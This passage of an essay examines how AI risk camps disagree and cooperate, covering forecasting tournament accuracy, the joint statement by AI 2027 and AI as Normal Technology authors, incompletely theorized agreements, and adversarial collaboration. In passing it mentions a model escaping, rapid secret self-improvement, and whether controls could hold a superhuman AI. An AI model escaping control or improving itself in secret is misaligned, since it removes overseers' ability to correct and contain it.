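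An OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by October 2026, which effectively answers the question about mathematics. Both groups had thought such success unlikely by 2030. Yet by their own forecasts, it should hardly change their estimates of the risk. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 20% after a "yes" and about 24% after a "no", and the median sceptic would put it at 0.12% and 0.10%. Participants spent only about ten minutes on each of these forecasts and might answer differently now.

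Forecasters' accuracy in the 2022 tournament doesn't yet show who is right about extinction either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known. Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, they had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and a forecaster's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimate of existential risk.

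### Eleven points of agreement

Opponents have also tried writing down what they agree on. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, some of the people who wrote *AI 2027* and some who wrote a rival essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, then drafted a joint statement. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen signed on from the *AI 2027* side, and Narayanan and Kapoor from the other. Asterisk published the 11-point statement in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

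By "strong AGI" they mean AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply.

| What both sides accept | Where they part |
|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, probably not before 2029. Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal. | The *AI 2027* authors think it more likely than not within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow feedback from the real world to limit the pace. |
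| AI may soon match experts on most existing benchmarks and still fail at everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. | How far benchmark scores predict usefulness. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet. | Whether something far bigger will quickly follow. |
| Alignment is unsolved, and AI must not control critical systems. | Whether other controls would hold a superhuman AI. |
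| Companies should accept transparency rules and outside audits, governments need their own expertise, and wider use of AI is generally good. | No stated disagreement. |
| Rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous. | Whether it would cause an explosion in ability or run into practical bottlenecks. |

This is a real achievement for people who disagree so sharply about the longer future, but the views they share can still be wrong. All five expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and the mathematical results of 2026 already make that forecast look too cautious.

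If both sides make the same predictions for the next few years, what happens in those years can't show which side is right about what follows. The Forecasting Research Institute had the same problem. The five were working on measurements that might distinguish between the two views sooner.

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has been grading its own forecasts. It conceded that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. According to the blog Second Thoughts, it also found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace it predicted. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), it nevertheless moved its expected dates slightly closer. Readers may disagree with the grading, but it gives them specific claims to dispute.

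### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on why

In *Bridging the gap* (2021), AI governance researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested that people worried about present harms and people worried about distant ones could cooperate without settling their disagreement. They borrowed legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. For instance, an AI ethics researcher and a risk researcher may both want to protect whistleblowers, the first so that employees can expose a biased product and the second so that they can report that a model has escaped.

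One sceptic in the 2023 study wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor also say that agreeing on policy matters more than sharing beliefs. But such an agreement extends only to the wording both sides accept, and a bill like SB 1047 has to define the harms it covers.

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence drew a broader coalition of this kind. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until there was wide scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. They included Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Such a wide range of signatories makes it harder to dismiss the fear as one party's cause. But people could sign without examining anyone's evidence, as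 they could with the statement on Anthropic a year later.

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and nearly 100 experts worked on its first full edition, published in January 2025. Its senior advisers included Hinton and Russell as well as Narayanan and Dietterich. The contributors covered bias, privacy and jobs as well as loss of control, and wrote that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was. They made no policy recommendations, which probably made it easier to agree on a text.

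The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name refers to both camps, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count it among existing efforts to bridge the two. No known before-and-after comparison shows that the association has changed what its participants believe or study.

### The case against bridging

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe conferences where each camp presents its priorities on separate panels and nobody asks the hard questions, which gives outsiders a false impression of unity. Some of the conflicts are about values. If one group would accept a less open AI industry to reduce the chance of catastrophe and another would not, more data on model behaviour may not resolve their disagreement.

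Companies can also use bridging as cover. A company could sponsor a joint event and talk about both fairness and extinction without changing its products. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of actors who borrow the other camp's concerns as "rhetorical cover". Kasirzadeh's affiliations include Google DeepMind, which is a reason to check their recommendations but not to reject them. A good check on such a partnership is whether the company accepts a test or rule it would otherwise have refused.

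Two camps that work closely together may also start making the same mistakes. Suppose each has a 40% chance of finding a dangerous flaw with its own method. If their chances are independent, at least one of them will find it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If they merge and use a single method, they will find or miss the same flaws, and the chance drops to 40%. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that separate lines of inquiry are valuable, so they argue for working together on particular problems rather than merging communities or philosophies.

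### Formats with evidence behind them

Adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree run a study together, has the most evidence behind it. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, nearly all outside AI, for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the results were better, and serious conflicts were rare. They seldom gave up their theories, though many gained a more precise idea of when each theory held.

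These scholars had all finished or nearly finished their projects, and nobody who had dropped out replied. Philip Tetlock, who also worked on the 2023 AI study, has long promoted the method. The evidence is therefore favourable testimony from people for whom the method worked, and it gives little reason to expect opponents' views to converge.

Less evidence supports moderated conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor took part in eight to ten such conversations in a year and found that they understood people better that way than through written rebuttals. They declined to answer Alexander's long critique of their essay point by point because he had treated self-improving AI as the central issue and they had not. They expected that their reply would likewise talk past him. This is one side's impression, but it fits the 2023 study, in which live calls and repeated summaries left each group able to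 state the other's case.

Opponents can also write a single poll question together, as the AI Policy Institute and Dean Ball did on SB 1047. That takes much less time, and neither side can blame the result on the other's wording.
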